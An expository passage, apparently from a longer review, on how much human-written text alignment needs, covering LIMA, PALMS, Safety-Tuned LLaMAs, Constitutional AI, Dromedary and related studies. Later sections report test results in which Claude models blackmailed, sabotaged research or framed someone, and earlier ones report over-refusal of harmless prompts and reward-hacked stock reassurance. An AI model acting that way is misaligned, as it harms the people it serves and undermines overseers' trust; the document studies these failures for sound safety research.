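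Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, dispute this way of dividing things. They found that training only the final layer was an inefficient way to adapt a model, so its failure on mathematics doesn't prove that the model lacked the necessary knowledge. They propose measuring how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score:

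$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\left\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\right\}$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, and *P* is a program that uses the model to score at least δ on the task *T*. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or new parameters, and its length in bits measures the added information. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found.

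One program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model from below 30% to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Reaching the best scores with the 7-billion-parameter model took about 5 million bits for mathematics and 25 million for following instructions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe critiques by Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and by Lambert (2025), who argued that the hypothesis is incomplete because many tasks keep improving with further training. The difference in program size helps explain this apparent conflict, since a little information can bring a large improvement even when reaching the best score requires far more.

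The definition would also work for values, though none of these tasks involves them. The score could be the share of moral cases in which a model gives the same verdict as a particular author. If the author's views resemble an outlook common in pretraining text, a short prompt might be enough to select it. If instead the author's yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 cases follow no pattern that the model can detect, reproducing them all would take about 1,000 bits, and they wouldn't help the model predict the next one. Most people's views fall between these extremes. They are coherent enough for examples to be useful, but they include exceptions that a model won't guess.

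### Tone, refusal and judgment

These studies give good evidence that a few exemplars can teach a model a tone and teach it to refuse openly harmful requests, though a smaller model's refusals may depend heavily on how the exemplar is worded. The evidence that exemplars teach judgment is much weaker, partly because the tests seldom distinguish judgment from tone or simple refusal. A model that refused every prompt containing the word "torture" would do well on most of the safety prompts that mention torture, but it would also refuse to answer a historian's questions about it.

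LIMA gave advice about drugging a neighbour's dog because the request didn't sound malicious enough. Lin and colleagues found the opposite error in Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model, which refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. A developer could test for both errors by writing pairs of prompts that look alike but need different answers. The dog prompt could be paired with one in which a vet has recommended a sedative for the user's own dog, which is terrified of fireworks, and the user asks how to hide the tablet in its food. A model that has learned only when to refuse will probably treat both prompts the same way.

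Passing such a test would show that the model can judge, but not that it learned its judgment from the exemplars. Nearly everyone opposes terrorism and secretly drugging a neighbour's pet, so a student model could have learned these views from pretraining. As with a generator's influence, only cases where the exemplars' author and the base model disagree can show what the exemplars added. Solaiman and Dennison partly addressed this by writing their ten targeted questions on topics that GPT-3 had handled badly. Comparing a model trained on all 80 answers with one trained on only the 70 general ones would have been even more informative.

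## How results change with the number of human-written examples

PALMS used 80 answers and LIMA used 1,000, and both models improved. Each result shows the effect of only one amount of human text. To find out how much is enough, researchers have to vary the amount and measure the model each time.

### What to hold fixed

Suppose an author has written verdicts on 1,000 moral cases, and a developer wants to know whether 100 would have been enough. The developer can train one student model on all 1,000 cases and several others on different random samples of 100. Several samples are needed because small samples differ a lot from one another. Random sampling is better than using the first 100 cases because the author's verdicts may have improved with practice or worsened with fatigue. It also reduces differences in topic coverage, which would be large if the first 100 cases were all about families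 and the later ones were about work.

Training time is harder to equalise. If two students, one with 100 verdicts and one with 1,000, each go through their data four times, the second gets ten times as many training steps. If both get the same number of steps, the first trains on each of its verdicts ten times as often and may memorise them.

The total volume of training data can change too. If the verdicts serve only as seeds, the developer can generate 10,000 items from either set. If the verdicts go into the training data themselves, using more of them must either increase the total or replace some synthetic items. Researchers have used both designs, which measure slightly different things.

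### The shape of the curve

Adding human-written examples can affect results in several ways. If there is a threshold, the examples do little until there are enough of them, and then performance jumps. If there are diminishing returns, each new example helps less than the one before. Performance can also decline after too many examples, usually because the student model applies what it learned from them in cases where it shouldn't.

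A simple curve for diminishing returns is

$$s(n) = s_0 + (s_{\max} - s_0)\,\frac{n}{n+h}$$

where *n* is the number of human-written items, *s*<sub>0</sub> is the score without any, *s*<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling, and *h* is the number of items that brings half of the possible gain. In an invented example, a student agrees with the author on 60% of test cases before training, the ceiling is 90%, and *h* is 50.

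| Human-written items | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 450 | 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the author (illustrative) | 60% | 75% | 80% | 84% | 87% | 88.5% |

The first 50 items raise agreement by 15 points. The 500 items between 450 and 950 raise it by 1.5 points, so on average each adds a hundredth as much as one of the first 50. More items of the same kind will never raise agreement above 90%, but something else might, such as clearer reasons or new kinds of cases.

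The value of *h* depends on what the researcher measures. Suppose it is 10 for tone and 500 for judgment. After 100 examples, the student would have made 91% of its possible gain in tone but only 17% in judgment. A researcher whose test mostly rewarded tone would see a nearly flat curve and might stop collecting examples too early.

### How PALMS arrived at 80

Solaiman and Dennison chose their number of examples by training the largest GPT-3 model on increasing numbers of questions and answers they had written themselves. The model's punctuation, its success in answering the question, and how closely its answers matched the training answers in length all mostly stopped improving at around 60 examples. They set their initial target at 70 to make sure they passed that point.

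Nearly all of these measures concern form. The researchers mention no test at this stage of whether the answers matched their positions on terrorism or beauty, so 60 is an estimate of how many examples GPT-3 needed to answer questions in the right form. The estimate also applies to one model trained at a thirtieth of the default learning rate, and different settings could give a different number.

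The researchers added ten questions on topics where GPT-3 was weak, bringing the total to 80. How many they added depended on which failures they found and chose to address. For value data, looking for failures seems a better way to decide what to write next than waiting until more examples stop improving the results.

### More of the same and something new

In LIMA, Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of data quantity by training a smaller LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the model's responses from 1 to 6, and the grade did not improve even with 16 times as much data.

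This is good evidence that more answers from the same source can be useless, but poor evidence that a very small set is enough, because the researchers found training more stable with at least 2,000 examples and presumably started there. The top score also depended on formatting. An answer got a 6 only if headings or lists made it easy to follow, while a useful and insightful but badly organised answer got a 5. A model may learn to use headings long before it learns everything else in the data.

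Self-Instruct's plateau, described earlier, concerned the amount of generated data and not the number of seeds.

In two other tests, Zhou and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000. Removing the quality and style filters from the Stack Exchange data lowered the grade by 0.5 points. Using wikiHow articles instead of filtered Stack Exchange answers also lowered it. They attribute this to a lack of diversity, because all the wikiHow prompts are "how to" questions, but acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways. Length may be one such difference, since the wikiHow answers in LIMA's main training set were more than three times as long as those from Stack Exchange. If the same was true here, the model trained on wikiHow scored lower despite training on much more text.

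A few examples of a new kind had a much larger effect. Adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's 1,000 examples nearly eliminated its failures in conversation. The researchers wrote ten of these dialogues and edited the other 20 from Stack Exchange comments. The share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%, and the new model did better in seven of the ten test conversations and tied in the other three.

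Six examples may also have been enough to teach LIMA to include the parts of an answer that a prompt specifies. An early version of the model often failed to do this. Zhou and colleagues added six examples with such requirements, including a product page with three named sections. The model could then write a marketing plan with five specified parts, although its training data contained no marketing plans. They tried only a few such prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how reliably the model can do this.

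Results therefore depend on the number of examples that teach the student model something it can't yet do. In a set of moral cases, the hundredth case about a friend's unpaid tax may add almost nothing, while the first about a sister's secret adds a good deal. But that first case may not help as widely as a dialogue did, because few moral problems involve a sister's secret, whereas almost every conversation depends on turn-taking.

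### When more safety examples cause needless refusals

A refusal expresses a judgment about a request, so safety data are closer to value data than most of LIMA's examples. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 of Alpaca's general instructions. The requests in the safety examples came from people who had tried to provoke harmful answers from a model. GPT-3.5 rewrote these requests as instructions and wrote the safe answers, which the researchers then reviewed. The study therefore varied the number of machine-written answers that people had checked, and results might change differently with the number of human-written answers.

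Without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Performance on general benchmarks hardly changed.

The researchers also tested the models on 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" After training on 2,000 safety examples, the model responded to more than half of these prompts with exaggerated caution. Most of the safety examples were refusals, so the model could do well on them by learning to refuse anything with a violent word in it. Adding helpful answers to harmless requests with similar wording might have let the researchers use more safety examples without making the model overcautious.

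The decline did not appear in the harmfulness scores, so a developer who tested only malicious requests would have had no reason to stop at 500 examples.

Adding safety examples also raised their share of the training set from 0.5% to 9%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their number from the effect of their share. If a developer had 200,000 general instructions instead of 20,000, 500 safety examples might have much less effect. Training steps increased too, but only by about 9%, which is unlikely to explain much of the change in results.

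The form of the examples mattered too. Students trained on questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", followed harmful instructions more often than students trained on instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house."

Bianchi and colleagues found a similar gap between opinions and actions. When asked for its opinion on whether violence against women was a migrants' issue, even the model without safety training gave a safe answer, but it complied when told to write a reason why it was. If the researchers had measured only stated opinions, they would have seen little need for safety examples. A test of loyalty could miss the same kind of gap if it asks for a student model's opinion but never puts the model in a situation where it has to keep a friend's secret.

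### Replacing human items with synthetic ones

The other design keeps the total number of items fixed and replaces human-written ones with synthetic ones. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) uses it on eight datasets, some for deciding whether a text supports a claim and others for answering questions about a passage. GPT-3.5 wrote the synthetic items, and Llama 3 8B was trained on the resulting data.

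Replacing 90% of the human data did little harm on almost all the datasets, but replacing the last 10% did much more harm. The table gives the results for question answering, scored by BLEU, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer.

| Dataset | All human | 10% human | No human |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| FairytaleQA (children's stories) | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
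| QAConv (emails and discussions) | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES (cause and effect) | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

The researchers then looked more closely at the end of the curve where almost all the data is synthetic, using 5,000 training items per dataset. Replacing 125 synthetic items with human ones raised the average score over three runs by about 2 points on QAConv, 9 on FairytaleQA, 10 on ROPES and 19 on CoQA. The results were uneven, and in two of the three CoQA runs the student did better with 125 human items than with 250.

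Human text still influenced the students in the last column, because each prompt used to generate their synthetic items contained three examples drawn at random from the human training data. In the terms used here, these students had a human share of zero but a nonzero dose. The drop therefore shows the effect of removing human items from the student's training set while still using them to guide the generator.

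About 90% of the claims GPT-3.5 wrote were true, compared with between 33% and 60% in the original datasets. The researchers knew the right proportions, so they could correct this by telling the model which kind of claim to write each time. Nobody has a reference figure for how often a model should advise people to report their friends.

### What the last human items teach

Part of the final drop may come from the length of the answers. The synthetic answers tended to be longer than the human ones, and a student model that copies their length will lose points even when its answer contains the right words. On CoQA, exact matches fell from 36% to 14% when the last human items were removed, but one of two looser measures, which check whether one text contains the other, stayed at 58%. On ROPES and QAConv, both looser measures fell as well, so length can't explain the whole drop.

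Another experiment supports this. Ashok and May trained student models on two fact-checking datasets and tested them on a third. Human data still helped, but accuracy no longer dropped sharply when the last of it was removed. Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 7.4 points as the human share went from 100% to zero, and about 27% of that loss came from removing the last quarter of the human data. Ashok and May measured only in steps of a quarter, so they could have missed a small drop in the last tenth.

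A few human-written examples seem especially valuable when the student is later given similar ones, perhaps because they show that dataset's conventions. In a different dataset, those conventions are less useful, and each human-written example contributes a more similar amount.

Someone can check the answers to all of these tasks against a text, so any conclusion about values is an inference. People who ask a model for advice will seldom describe one of the seed cases, so the experiment with a different test dataset is the better comparison. On that basis, a developer shouldn't expect a handful of human verdicts to have an outsized effect on unfamiliar problems.

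Human text may also matter more for values than for facts. Ashok and May cite earlier research in which synthetic data was less useful for more subjective classification tasks, and other work in which GPT-3.5 often disagreed with people on important ethical questions. If the generator disagrees with the human author, replacing the author's items with synthetic ones changes the values expressed in the data as well as the wording.

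The drop also came at different shares of human-written data in tests with Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian. The researchers suggest that the share depends on how much data exists in a language. Something similar might apply to moral traditions that appear rarely in pretraining text, but the researchers tested only factual claims.

### What a human item is worth

Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic items it takes to match 200 human ones. They trained students on synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted the curve

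$$y = a_0 + a_1 \log x$$

where *x* is the number of synthetic items and *y* is the score. They then added 200 human items to a synthetic set, measured the new score *y\**, and calculated the size of a purely synthetic set that would reach it:

$$x^* = \exp\left(\frac{y^* - a_0}{a_1}\right)$$

On WANLI, a dataset about whether one statement follows from another, the average answer was over 17,000 additional synthetic items. On FairytaleQA, the average was about 282,000, although the median was 37,000. On FEVER, whose claims come from Wikipedia, the median was 237, because performance soon stopped improving with either kind of data.

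The largest of these numbers are extrapolated from far beyond the range of the data. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the synthetic data adds the same number of points. If a doubling adds one point, matching a five-point gain takes 32 times as much synthetic data, and matching a ten-point gain takes 1,024 times as much. A small error in the slope can therefore greatly change the estimate. Ashok and May advise against taking the numbers literally, and suggest that some human data may bring improvements that no amount of synthetic data would.

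Even by the WANLI estimate, 200 human items are worth the money only if each costs less than about 85 times as much as a synthetic one. At Lambert's prices for preference judgments, given earlier, the ratio is above 100, so synthetic items would be a slightly cheaper way to get the same result, though those prices are for a different kind of work. Human value data therefore has to be justified by the judgments that only the author can supply.

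### How little human annotation pipelines have used

Some complete training pipelines have used very little human annotation. NVIDIA used about 20,000 human-annotated items to align Nemotron-4 340B, a model from 2024. Half were for supervised fine-tuning, and the other half were for reward model training and preference training. NVIDIA's pipeline generated more than 98% of the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

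NVIDIA relied on more human text than the 20,000 examples. It took real users' requests from public collections of conversations, and its first generator was a chat model that another company had already aligned. NVIDIA's reward model scored answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. These ratings can teach a model to prefer a correct and readable answer about the friend's tax, but they can't teach it whether to recommend reporting him.

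In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) started with the base version of Llama 3 8B, rather than an already aligned generator, and 9,000 labelled items. Of these, 5,000 were prompts with answers for the first fine-tuning. The other 4,000 were human ratings, from 0 to 10, of two answers to each of 2,000 prompts, which the researchers used to train the same base model as a judge.

The model then wrote 100 million prompts, and the researchers selected 50,000 of them for each round of training. The model generated 200 answers to each selected prompt, and the judge picked the best one. The researchers then trained the base model again on the original 5,000 examples and all the answers selected so far. GPT-4o scored the results out of 10.

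| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base, with three examples in its prompt | 4.00 |
| After fine-tuning on the 5,000 examples | 7.94 |
| After the later rounds on generated data | 8.22 |
| Meta's chat version | 8.25 |

The first fine-tuning closed about 93% of the gap between the base model and Meta's version, which used millions of human annotations. The later rounds, which used generated answers, closed most of the rest.

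The judge's results show that the value of a label depends on how a developer uses it. Fine-tuning on the 4,000 ratings raised the judge's accuracy on a standard test from 49% to 67%. Yasunaga and colleagues then replaced the single whole-number score that the judge wrote with an average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. This raised accuracy to 85%, a gain as large as the one from the ratings, without any new human data.

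ALMA tested only one number of human examples, 9,000, so fewer might also have worked. The benchmarks mainly tested helpfulness and accuracy, and the researchers left deeper study of safety to future work.

Training for safety alone can require far fewer human-written examples. Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*, report improving the safety of nine open models with fewer than 50 human annotations. People wrote one short instruction to answer safely and another to answer harmfully. The model expanded both, then used them to write a harmless and a toxic answer to each dangerous request. Training made the harmless answers more probable and the toxic ones less probable.

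Here too, the count leaves out some human text, because the researchers took the method's ten areas of risk, such as privacy violations, from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. Gemini wrote the ten seed requests. The researchers also argue that self-alignment suits safety because safety is much narrower than human values as a whole. Their result therefore gives little reason to expect that 50 annotations would be enough for general moral advice.

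### Rules and exceptions

None of these experiments varied the number of human-written verdicts and measured how often the student agreed with the verdicts' author on new cases. They mostly measured lessons that many examples repeat, such as how long an answer should be or when to refuse. Some moral lessons also repeat across examples. If an author always tells users to speak to a person before reporting them, dozens of cases will show it. A model already trained on documents about the author's principles may need even fewer.

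An exception appears only in the cases it applies to. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of moral case, and the generator's judgments match the author's on 800 of them. Of the other 200, 150 follow from a single rule that the generator doesn't use, and 50 are separate exceptions. If a dozen examples are enough to teach the rule, about 80 randomly chosen cases will include them, and agreement will rise from 80% to about 95%. Progress is then very slow. Even after the author has judged 1,000 random cases, about 18 of the 50 exceptions will probably still be missing, and agreement will be about 98%.

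The missing exceptions could include the cases the author cares about most, even if that curve looks almost flat after the first hundred cases, so that a developer might reasonably conclude that more human writing was a waste. The author could find these exceptions with much less writing by reading the generator's answers and writing new verdicts where it goes wrong, but would still have to read many answers that were already right.

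## Written principles as instructions to the generator

A written principle applies to cases its author never considered, so it may cover exceptions better than verdicts written one at a time. But the principle still has to be applied to each case, and with synthetic data the generator usually does this when it writes an answer, revises one or chooses between two.

### Critique and revision

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed the best-known method of this kind at Anthropic and described it in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted an assistant that would explain its objections to a harmful request instead of giving a stock refusal, and they wanted to train it without asking people to judge which answers were harmful. They started with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless.

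In the first stage, the program gives this model a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer. It then adds a written request to criticise the answer, for example by identifying ways in which it is unethical or illegal, and after the critique, a written request to revise the answer. In this stage, a principle is a pair of these requests. In one example, the prompt was a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model named an app for the purpose. In its critique, the model wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy, and in its revision it advised against the plan.

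The researchers wrote 16 of these principles. The program revised every answer four times, drawing one principle at random each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers. They left the principles and critiques out of the training data, so the method works much like context distillation.

The randomly drawn principle can change the answer considerably. In a published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks, and the second critique describes that answer as perfect. The objection in the fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the final revision omits any mention of illegality. The program had presumably drawn the one principle that concerns children, although nothing in the question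 suggests that a child wrote it.

The tax case would depend just as much on chance. One principle is to avoid legally questionable advice, which might turn "speak to your friend first" into "report him". Another is to say what a caring friend or therapist would say, which favours patience. Each principle has about a 23% chance of being drawn at least once in four draws, so the program would never apply the second one to most answers. Across the whole dataset, however, the program used each principle about 45,700 times, and the student would learn some mixture of their effects.

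Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision directly, without a critique. Smaller models wrote more harmful revisions this way, but large models did about as well as they had with critiques. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its original answers. The request to revise seems to account for most of the reduction in harm.

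To stop the model from confusing critiques with revisions, the Anthropic researchers put worked examples of both in its prompt. In two of the five examples, the original answer is already good and the revision repeats it. Ngweta and colleagues included one such example in their set of five. Without examples of this kind, a generator might learn that every answer needs changing. Worked examples deserve as much checking as the principles, because they can contain errors too. One critique in the Anthropic set says that arson "should be condoned", presumably a slip for "condemned".

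### Choosing between two answers

The second stage replaces the people who would normally compare answers for harmfulness. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each prompt. A feedback model then reads the conversation, both answers (labelled A and B) and one of 16 further principles, again drawn at random. One of these asks for the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The label for the pair is

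$$t = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}$$

where *P*(A) and *P*(B) are the probabilities that the feedback model gives to each letter as its reply. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the label is 0.75 in favour of A. Graded labels worked much better than recording only the winner. The rest is ordinary preference training, with a reward model that learns from these labels.

In some runs, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. It then usually strongly favored one answer, which made the labels nearly 0 or 1, and the student models gave more extreme responses. Restricting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 solved this. That range, which limited how strongly each judgment could count, was not part of the constitution.

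Too much training also made some student models harsh toward users or led them to end most replies to harmful prompts with stock reassurance that the user was valued and cared for. The reward model evidently scored such phrases highly, so the models learned to overuse them.

### The human text behind the principles

Bai and colleagues describe the principles as the only human oversight in their method. That is fair for judgments about harm, but people supplied much more text than the principles alone.

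| Human contribution | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Principles for critique and revision | 16 | Steer the revisions |
| Principles for comparison | 16 | Steer the preference labels |
| Worked critiques and revisions | 5 | Show the generator the format |
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | Supply cases for the generator to answer |
| Prompts asking for ordinary help | 135,296 | Keep the student helpful |
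| Comparisons of answers for helpfulness | 135,296 | Train the reward model, along with the generated labels |

A model wrote another 140,335 harmful prompts from examples, but people still wrote about 56% of the prompts in the first stage and made about 43% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. The helpful model that wrote and revised the answers was also trained on human feedback.

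The human-written prompts worked as seed cases without verdicts. Crowdworkers wrote them to bait a model into saying something harmful, so what they tried largely determined which harms the data covered. A principle about honesty between friends would have had little effect if nobody had tried to provoke the model on that subject.

In the final test, crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and chose the better response. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with Constitutional AI were rated less harmful than those trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply if both were equally harmless, whereas the older human judgments had often rewarded evasion. Still, when the developer's idea of a good answer changed, Constitutional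 AI had the advantage of needing only a few new sentences rather than thousands of new labels.

### Principles before the answer

Constitutional AI depends on a model that can already follow instructions. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried to do without one. They used the base version of LLaMA 65B as both generator and student, and named the trained model Dromedary.

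"Principle-Driven Self-Alignment" puts 16 principles and five worked examples at the start of the prompt. In one example, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. A passage labelled as internal thoughts states that the model's knowledge ends in 2021 and cites the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge. The answer then states this limit and gives the information the model does have. Given a new question after these examples, the model wrote similar thoughts, selected the principles that seemed relevant, and answered. In Constitutional AI, the program selects the principle at random instead.

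The questions came from the Self-Instruct loop with its original 175 seeds, plus 20 human-written types of question that a model is likely to get wrong, such as those that need legal expertise. This produced 366,718 questions. About 1,800 tokens of principles and examples preceded each question, and 258,878 of the answers remained after filtering.

Sun and colleagues then removed the principles, the examples and the internal thoughts, and trained the base model on the questions and answers alone. With *c* for the guidance and *x* for the question, context distillation generates an answer *y* and trains on it as follows:

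$$y \sim \pi_{\text{gen}}(\cdot \mid c, x), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The guidance affects the generator's answers but is not included in the loss, so the student can learn a principle only from the pattern it leaves across many answers. The student trained this way beat the base model given the full prompt on the researchers' alignment tests. Its answers were often too short, so the researchers repeated the process with a prompt that encouraged longer ones.

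### What fewer than 300 lines taught

Sun and colleagues report using fewer than 300 lines of human annotation, including 195 seed prompts, the 16 principles and the five examples. This count excludes 910 question-answer pairs, adapted from another project, that taught the model to identify itself correctly. It also doesn't show how much of the text concerned values. Most of the principles are about method, such as reasoning step by step or asking for clarification. Only the first, which tells the assistant to discourage illegal, immoral or harmful activity, is mainly ethical.

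The gains were just as uneven. On a multiple-choice test of about 200 pairs of answers, the share of correct choices rose from the base model's 71% to 91% on harmlessness, from 83% to 86% on helpfulness, and from 72% to 74% on honesty. Each category had only about 50 pairs, so the gain in honesty amounts to one extra correct choice. The later training on longer answers lowered the overall score from 85% to 83%.

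On TruthfulQA, before the training on longer answers, the share of truthful answers had risen from 57% to 74%, but the share that were both truthful and informative had risen only from 53% to 57%. Much of the improvement in truthfulness must therefore have come from answers that told the user little, as when a model avoids false statements by saying it doesn't know.

One sample answer shows the same pattern on a question of value. When asked whether one can trust Asians, Dromedary replied that, as an AI language model, it couldn't give a definitive answer, and then gave a numbered list of poll results about Americans' attitudes to Asians. This closely follows the example about the president, in which the model says it can't answer and then lists related facts. That form works when the model lacks knowledge, but not when the question rests on a prejudice. The principles used in Constitutional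 AI didn't produce a reply that most people would want to copy either. A model trained with them immediately condemned the stereotype, but also suggested that the user might seek therapy and become "an equal opportunity employer".

Sun and colleagues left testing the addition and removal of individual principles to future work. Without such tests, the effect of the 16 principles can't be separated from that of the five examples, and the poll answer suggests that the examples had a strong influence. For a second version, the researchers rewrote the examples in a fuller style. The new model responded better without the extra training on longer answers, although it also started from a newer base model.

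### Good conduct and the reasons for it

Dromedary's training data omitted the model's reasoning about the rules. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the reasoning in an answer may be more valuable as training data than the good conduct it accompanies. "Reasoning" here means the explanation a user can read, because the researchers switched off the model's separate thinking process when making the data.

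The misconduct figures average three tests, in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues think the misconduct happened mainly because nearly all of Claude's earlier safety training data was ordinary conversation in which the model used no tools.

They first tried to close the gap directly with the filtered transcripts described earlier, which reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. A language model had selected those transcripts, and selecting them with the reward model from Claude's ordinary training worked even less well, probably because the reward model judged such situations poorly.

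The researchers then added an instruction to the system prompt while Claude wrote the transcripts, and deleted it before training. They tested short instructions on single themes, including honesty, transparency and deference to human decisions. The best instruction combined these themes in three sentences totaling 77 words. It told the model to admit uncertainty, work openly within established rules and oppose deception. It also told the model to argue loudly against any rule it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans. Training on the resulting transcripts produced the rate of about 3% reported earlier.

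Both datasets contained only transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation. The results were similar when Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the runs with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every set. The datasets differed mostly in how the assistant explained its decision. In a transcript written without an instruction, an assistant that inspects damaged ships discusses safety and a competing system at length, then rejects sabotage in one sentence. In a transcript written with the best instruction, the assistant lists its ethical obligations, starting with "I am explicitly opposed to deception and must operate transparently within established rules".

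That sentence nearly repeats the deleted instruction. Context distillation removes the guidance from the prompt, but the generator may already have copied its wording into the answers the student trains on. To measure how much human text has reached the student, a developer should therefore search the answers for it as well as count what went into the prompts.

This comparison is good evidence that a small amount of text in the prompt can change what the student learns, because little else differed. The drop from 15% to 3% may slightly overstate the effect, since the researchers used the same tests to pick the best of several instructions, but it is probably too large to be explained by that selection alone.

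They also tried the reverse, with an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve one's goals. They kept this one in the training prompt and paired it with answers in which the assistant behaved very well. Misconduct fell further, presumably because the student was trained to behave well under pressure to misbehave.

### Six steps to difficult advice

Training on situations that resemble a test makes the test less informative, because the student model may learn to recognise the set-up and behave well there without improving elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues therefore preferred the "difficult advice" data, in which only the user faces a dilemma.

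The main human-written text in this pipeline was Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, the company's final authority on the character and behaviour it wants from Claude. Anthropic intends its other guidance and training to agree with it. The table shows where this and other instructions entered the pipeline.

| Step | What Claude did | Guidance in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divided the constitution into parts that separate prompts could address | The constitution and a summary of the unwanted behaviour |
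| 2 | Invented scenarios, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work | A principle drawn from the constitution |
| 3 | Wrote a system prompt and a user's message | The scenario and instructions for the task |
| 4 | Rewrote the prompts | Notes on what makes a prompt realistic |
| 5 | Drafted an answer | An instruction with a relevant passage of the constitution |
| 6 | Rewrote the answer in a fresh conversation | The relevant section of the constitution |

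The notes for step 4 are mostly about style. One criticism is that generated users, unlike real people, introduce themselves by name and write long, well-organised messages. Leaving this step out made no clear difference to misconduct, so realistic wording in the questions seems to have mattered much less than the quality of the answers, at least for this test.

A more capable generator isn't necessarily a better source of value data. Kutasov and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 for this work over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus was more prone to agentic misalignment.

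One transcript, which they picked at random, shows how much the generator still had to rely on its own judgment. A security architect for a power grid explains that staff must approve any automated defence that could affect more than 10% of capacity. Attackers are exploiting the delay, and the architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to recommend a number. It says that operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should share the decision, and suggests letting software take easily reversible steps immediately while people approve the serious ones. This advice is sensible and reflects a general concern for human oversight, but an equally careful adviser might have proposed a provisional limit and listed the conditions for it. A principle in favour of oversight supports either answer, so Claude probably used its own judgment to choose between them.

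This advice worked as well as a far larger set of scenarios like those in the test. It also did better on a broader automated assessment of Claude's behaviour, where training on the scenarios brought little benefit. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

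Advice transferred to conduct, which is surprising because Bianchi and colleagues had found models that expressed safe opinions and then complied with harmful instructions. The transfer may have happened because the advice in this dataset works through the reasons for and against an action, and a model can reason the same way about its own choices. The trained model did so in a sample from the blackmail test, where it listed five options, considered what was wrong with exploiting an executive's affair, and accepted its own shutdown.

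### What the missing rewrite shows

Without step 6, misconduct was 19%, so Kutasov and colleagues credit that step with a 19-fold reduction. But the step gives Claude a second attempt at the answer, an explicit order to bring it closer to the constitution, and the relevant section to work from, and leaving out the step removes all three. Some human text also remains without the step, because the prompt for the first draft already included a passage of the constitution about being safe.

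| First draft | Rewrite | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| With a passage of the constitution | None | 19% |
| With a passage of the constitution | With the relevant section | 1% |
| With a passage of the constitution | A general request to improve the answer | Not reported |
| Without the constitution | With the relevant section | Not reported |

The third row would be the most useful addition. If a general request to improve the answer also reduced misconduct to nearly 1%, the second attempt would explain most of the gain, and the constitution would have added little at that point. If misconduct stayed near 19%, the constitution's text would look essential. *Constitutional AI* doesn't resolve this, because every revision in that study followed a written principle.

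Kutasov and colleagues think newer models could probably combine the draft and the rewrite in a single attempt. Doing so wouldn't show how much of the improvement comes from the constitution's content.

The results of the two experiments are also in some tension. In the scenarios, a 77-word instruction during a single draft reduced misconduct from 15% to 3%. In the advice data, a single draft written with a passage of the constitution resulted in 19%, hardly better than no training. The data may explain the difference, since the scenarios were much closer to the test and had about ten times as many tokens. Or the short instruction may have been better at getting Claude to explain its reasons. Quoting a constitution in the system prompt may therefore not be enough to put its values into the data.

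Neither experiment shows whether the student learned its judgment from the written principles or from the generator. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers that later improved its own behavior, so it could already produce the right judgment when given a suitable prompt. A developer could learn more by writing a principle that contradicts the generator's default, such as an instruction to report a friend's unpaid tax immediately, and seeing which view the student adopts.

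### Limits and a follow-up

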